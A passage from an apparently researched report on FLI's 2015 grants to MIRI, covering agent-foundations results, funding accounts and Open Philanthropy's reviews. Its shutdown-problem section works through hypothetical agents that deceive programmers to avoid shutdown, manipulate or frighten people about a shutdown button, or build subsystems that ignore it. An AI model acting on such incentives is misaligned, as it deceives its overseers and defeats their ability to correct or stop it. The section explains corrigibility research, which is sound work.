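The theorem covers any two programs that cooperate on finding such a proof, even if their code is quite different, provided the search limits are large enough. In 2014 Fallenstein and others had found similar behaviour in idealised agents that could search through proofs of any length, which no physical computer could run. Critch showed that real programs could do the same, though the theorem gives no figure for how large k must be. MIRI had expected this result and valued it as confirmation and as a new tool. Critch credits an FLI grant with a different number from the one in Kumar's code,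 which is good evidence that the larger award supported this work.

The wider framework had a weakness. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and one considers defecting. Its output can't physically affect the other, so causal reasoning suggests it would gain a point by defecting. But if it were going to defect, the other would have found no proof of cooperation and would have defected too. Recognizing this requires logical counterfactuals, which involve reasoning from false mathematical statements, a problem that logical induction leaves unsolved.

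Proof-based agents handle counterfactuals badly. If a program provably takes $5, then "if it takes $10, it gets nothing" is also provable, because the first half is false. MIRI called the lack of logical counterfactuals a serious weakness of proof-based decision theory. Its researchers tried to separate sensible counterfactuals from empty ones by the length of their proofs, but abandoned the approach. Scott Garrabrant proposed a conjecture along these lines and then a revised one, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both were false. Revathi Kumar's profile of the Fallenstein project acknowledges the problem and presents logical induction as a possible remedy.

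### The shutdown problem

The first aim of the Fallenstein award was to improve models of corrigible agents. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had set out the main test case in January 2015, before the competition opened. An agent has a shutdown button, and the problem is to give it goals that meet five conditions:

- it shuts down if someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent the press;
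- it has no incentive to cause the press;
- any successors or subsystems it builds also obey the button;
- otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

The obvious approach, rewarding the agent for its task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does, can give it an incentive to deceive its programmers. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a press. Deception would cut that chance to 10 per cent but reduce the task's value to 9 points. Honesty then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while deception has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3.

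Raising the reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20 points, honesty yields 15, while spending 1 point to raise the chance that the button is pressed to 90 per cent yields 18.9. An agent that couldn't reach the button might even do harm to frighten people into pressing it.

In this example, a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives. But the value of the task changes as the agent learns and acts, so the balance would not last. Soares and colleagues therefore examined "utility indifference", a technique from Stuart Armstrong at Oxford that keeps adjusting the shutdown reward. In their version, the expected value is always the same whether or not the button is pressed.

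An agent of this kind shuts down when the button is pressed, and it will not accept even a small loss to change the chance that this happens. But it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it will not spend any effort on making the machinery stop when the agent shuts down, so it fails the fourth condition.

The agent also has a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press rises from 5 to 10, and the agent also gets 10 after a press because of the adjustment. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

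Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five conditions. They doubted that any simple combination of the two rewards would work, and found it hard even to define "shut down" for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Researchers were still proposing solutions years later. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends agents whose goal is to be shut down, and argues that the design can overcome the danger that they will manipulate people into shutting them down.

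Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, from the last paper on FLI's list, address the related danger that a system searching for the highest-scoring action will find a bizarre one its designers never meant to reward. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. If ordinary actions carry a small expected harm, this choice can make that harm at most ten times larger.

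### How MIRI rated its progress

Each year, MIRI published a rating of its progress in each research area and compared it with its prediction. In the table below, error tolerance includes corrigibility and quantilizers. Value specification concerns how to give a system the right goals, and naturalized induction is learning by an agent that is part of its own environment.

| Research area | 2015: predicted | 2015: rated | 2016: predicted | 2016: rated |
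|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak to modest |

The 2016 predictions here come from MIRI's review of that year. A later review, MIRI (2018), lists logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection under their new names and gives the 2016 prediction for both as "modest". This matches the 2015 predictions, so it is probably a copying error.

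MIRI rated its own work on a scale without fixed standards, so the high ratings are weak evidence of value. The low ratings are more believable, because MIRI had no reason to understate its success to donors. MIRI did best on embedded agents, the grant's second aim, and made modest progress on the decision theory behind the third. It fell short two years in a row on error tolerance, which included the first aim.

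In its review of 2015, MIRI said that corrigibility had been a mid-level priority and that its results in the area were small repairs to existing ideas. It suggested that corrigibility might be less tractable than it had thought, or might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty. A corrigible system has to understand that its operators may not know everything that follows from their own preferences, and MIRI had no good model of that kind of ignorance until logical induction.

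The explanation for 2016 was more practical. The research was still very preliminary, and staff had spent much of the second half of the year writing up results and proposals, which Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, considered one of MIRI's main mistakes of the year. MIRI also won $75,000 from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for a corrigibility project with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, but it could not fill the research post in time and the project was cancelled.

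### From agent foundations to "Embedded Agency"

In 2016 MIRI opened a second research agenda, led by Taylor, on aligning systems built with machine learning. MIRI intended it to bring more work on error tolerance and value specification, but cut back on it in 2017 after finding it less tractable than its other work. The researchers on it left for other projects.

Garrabrant reorganised the agent foundations agenda in the same year, and later wrote an introduction to the new version, "Embedded Agency", with Abram Demski. Embedded agency had been one aim of the Fallenstein award, and was now the name of the whole programme. Its four parts were decision theory, embedded world-models (how an agent represents a world that contains it), robust delegation (how it can trust successors or helpers) and subsystem alignment (how to stop parts of a system from working against the whole). Trust in successors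 and corrigibility both came under robust delegation, so error tolerance no longer had a rating of its own.

MIRI rated its 2017 progress on a scale where 1 meant limited, 3 modest and 5 sizable. It gave itself 3 for decision theory and 2 for embedded world-models, both as predicted, and 4 for robust delegation, compared with a prediction of 1. These scores covered only public research. Since early 2017 MIRI had been withholding more and more of its results, and it had begun new lines of work, based on programming and experiments, that it said little about in public.

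Roughly the second half of the Fallenstein award fell within this period of secrecy. Outsiders can trace the award's early results through papers and acknowledgements, but they have much less evidence of what the later instalments funded. Researchers outside MIRI have continued to publish some work on the same foundations, including the 2025 paper that completed the grain of truth proof.

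## How the awards appear in MIRI's revenue, and how the next funder judged the work

MIRI recorded money from FLI in 2015 and 2016. The two sums total about $86,000 less than the awards MIRI administered, a gap roughly equal to one yearly instalment of the Fallenstein award. FLI's money soon became a small part of MIRI's income, because Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for the 2015 competition, began to fund MIRI directly.

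### What MIRI recorded

| Year | Contributions | From FLI | FLI's share | Total revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | $166,943 | 10.5% | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | $83,309 | 3.6% | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | None named | – | Not given in MIRI's review | Just under $2.1 million |

The figures for contributions and FLI payments come from MIRI's reviews of 2015, 2016 and 2017. The 2017 review also gives that year's spending. Revenue and spending for 2015 and 2016 come from MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016. Total revenue is higher than contributions because it includes investment income, book sales and other small items.

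In January 2016, MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* gave lower estimates for 2015, about $170,000 from FLI and $1.3 million in all. The final total was nearly $300,000 higher, probably mostly because MIRI counted a one-time contribution of $219,000 from an anonymous funder in 2015. The tax filing shows exactly $219,000 in uncollected pledges and grants at both the start and the end of 2016, so MIRI seems to have recorded the gift well before the cash arrived.

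This is normal under accrual accounting, which MIRI adopted in 2014. Under this method, an organisation records a promised gift once the promise is firm, regardless of when the money arrives. The FLI figures likewise show what MIRI recorded each year, and the bank transfers may have had different dates.

The other differences are small. Contributions in the tax filing are $5 higher than in MIRI's review for 2015 and $7,539 lower for 2016. MIRI said that it often made small corrections to its donation data and that it tracked donations slightly differently from how it had to report them.

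FLI's money mattered most in 2015. MIRI's contributions grew by 28 per cent that year even though Peter Thiel, previously a major donor, stopped giving. FLI's $166,943 was equal to almost half of the increase. In 2016 MIRI spent $1,149,941 on its research programme, and FLI's payment that year was equal to about 7 per cent of that. MIRI also took in $594,116 more than it spent in 2016. Even without a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the surplus would have been slightly larger than FLI's payment.

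### The missing instalment

MIRI administered three of the 2015 awards: $250,000 for Fallenstein's project, $49,310 for AI Impacts and $36,750 for Ramana Kumar's project. Together they come to $336,060. If MIRI recorded both smaller awards in full in 2015, the amount left for the Fallenstein award that year is

$166,943 − $49,310 − $36,750 = $80,883.

This is close to $83,333, a third of $250,000, and fits MIRI's statement that it would receive about $80,000 a year from FLI for the next two years. The $83,309 recorded in 2016 is $24 short of a third.

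MIRI had a good reason to treat the awards differently. The later years of the Fallenstein award were conditional, and a charity does not normally record a conditional promise as revenue until it has met the condition. The AI Impacts award was meant to last only about a year. MIRI reported that $80,480 of its 2015 contributions were for AI Impacts, enough to include that whole award.

On this reading, MIRI should have recorded a third instalment in 2017. The receipts for 2015 and 2016 add up to $250,252, which leaves $85,808 of the three awards unaccounted for. MIRI did not name FLI among its main sources of money for 2017, but this alone proves little, since the smallest source it named gave $200,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page is stronger evidence. The version last updated in November 2021, and still online in 2024, gives FLI's lifetime total as $250,252, exactly the sum of the 2015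 and 2016 receipts, so it seems to include nothing from FLI after 2016.

If MIRI recorded the two smaller awards in full, $164,192 of the $250,252 total came from the Fallenstein award and $86,060 came from the awards for AI Impacts and Kumar. The total is close to the full $250,000 Fallenstein award only because the two smaller awards together were worth about as much as one instalment of it.

There are several possible explanations for the gap:

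- FLI paid the third instalment, but MIRI left it off the list or recorded it under another name. The list is a public acknowledgement of donors and not a set of accounts. If the payment came through FLI's donor-advised fund, for example, MIRI might have credited the charity that hosted the fund.
- FLI reduced or ended the grant after the second year, as its rules allowed, or MIRI did not seek to renew it. By late 2017 MIRI had far more money than it had expected and was keeping much of its new research private.
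- Part of the gap belongs to the smaller awards. MIRI may have recorded less than the full $36,750 for Kumar's project, for instance, in which case more of the recorded money came from the Fallenstein award.

The published totals do not show which explanation is right. ProPublica gives FLI's total expenses for each year but does not break them down by recipient. FLI's full tax filings are the best place to look for the payment, because American charities must itemise grants of more than $5,000 to domestic organisations but can omit their donors' names from the public copy. The auditor's report for 2017, listed on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page, might also show whether MIRI still expected money from FLI.

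By 30 April 2026, FLI's total on MIRI's *Top Contributors* page had risen by exactly $162,000, to $412,252. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for donors such as Jaan Tallinn to make, lists a grant of the same amount from FLI in its second round of 2023. FLI was to give the $162,000 and Tallinn $179,000 to AI Impacts, with MIRI as the charity that would receive the money. The new total therefore still does not include a third instalment of the Fallenstein award.

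### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to MIRI and set up an unusually thorough review of its research. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Three of them are also on FLI's list of outputs from the Fallenstein award.

| Work | On FLI's list? | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | No | Two advisers, one outside academic |
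| Optimal Predictors, a draft by Vanessa Kosoy | No | Two advisers, two outside academics |
| Inductive Coherence | Yes | Two advisers, two outside academics |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | Yes | Two advisers, two outside academics |
| Logical induction, then unpublished | Yes, as the finished paper | One staff member, one adviser |

Kosoy's draft took a separate approach to logical uncertainty. MIRI had not written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so outside academics did not review it. Instead, MIRI presented the result to Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, and to Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers.

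The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who had also served on FLI's 2015 panel. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to AI safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss what they had found.

The selection was not a fair sample of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured results by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might produce, and that avoided older work Christiano might have done with MIRI. The five items did not include reflective oracles, which Christiano had helped to develop. They also did not include the grain of truth paper or Critch's theorem on cooperation, which are both on FLI's list.

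Open Philanthropy published its conclusions in September 2016, saying that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It summed up the reviewers' opinion of most of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers' discussion suggested that the five items together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would be much more productive. This is a harsh comparison for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but the five items were not all of MIRI's output for that money.

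The second criticism was about relevance. Most advisers did not think solving the problems in the agent foundations agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less sure of its overall judgement that other research had more potential. Some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if done well.

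The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was the main exception to the poor opinion of MIRI's technical work. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called the result an important milestone. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that the implementation would take them well under a year.

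The same reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet applied their method to any self-updating program and seemed to lack a working proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need. The reviewer advised them to build their next project around a specific piece of software. Kumar's later difficulties with the Botworld agents support the reviewer's warning that nobody could predict how well the method would work in practice.

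Open Philanthropy's advisers admired the paper too, but doubted that advanced AI would face the problem it addressed. One adviser expected future systems to learn to reason well through training, so people would have to test them to establish their reliability. A system that judged its own reliability from evidence, as people do, would probably not run into Löb's theorem. This adviser still thought the work about as promising as other AI safety research, such as the proposals submitted to FLI. He or she found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind the other research, but thought the case for its relevance was much stronger if they held.

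A second adviser was less favourable. The adviser expected AI systems to use logic where it helped, but not to base all their reasoning on proof. Even for systems that did rely on proof, the adviser saw easier ways round the obstacle. Designers could settle for a fixed number of successors, or let a system improve only certain parts of itself within simple limits. MIRI knew of these options and did not find them fully satisfying. The adviser thought MIRI's dissatisfaction was reasonable, but rated the paper as less promising than usual for safety research.

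### MIRI's reply and the first grant

Before the reviews began, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the work, and a funder had no quick way to tell good research at MIRI from bad. Open Philanthropy accepted that the research was hard to judge, but saw no compelling alternative to the review. MIRI's prediction answers the criticism about relevance less well, since Dewey had spent weeks studying the agenda and talking to MIRI's staff.

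MIRI described the reviews as generally quite critical, and Nate Soares published a response. MIRI hoped further discussion would bring the two organisations closer to agreement on which problems mattered most. Given Open Philanthropy's ties to MIRI, its criticism carries more weight than its earlier praise for the FLI panel.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. The $500,000 was six times what MIRI recorded from FLI that year.

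The main reason was uncertainty. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and few people were clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested he might understand the work's value better, though he had collaborated with MIRI.

Several of the other reasons had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field. It also hoped for better results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

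The funder also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and it worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience of machine learning. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but said that after two years it would probably need a stronger case for the research or other new achievements.

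### The grant of 2017

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than planned, awarding MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

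FLI's Fallenstein award helped pay for *Logical Induction*, the result that won MIRI a much larger grant from the Open Philanthropy Project. The new grant paid $1.25 million in 2017, about 15 times what FLI had paid the year before. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI attributes the decision to the funder's more favourable view of MIRI's technical output.

That is accurate, but the change was limited. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance, given its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's work had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. The enthusiastic reviewer remains anonymous, and that one review does not cancel out the doubts of several other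 experts.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years and said that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before. It awarded another $7,703,750 in 2020. By November 2021, MIRI listed Open Philanthropy's total contributions as $14,758,050, nearly 60 times the total from FLI.
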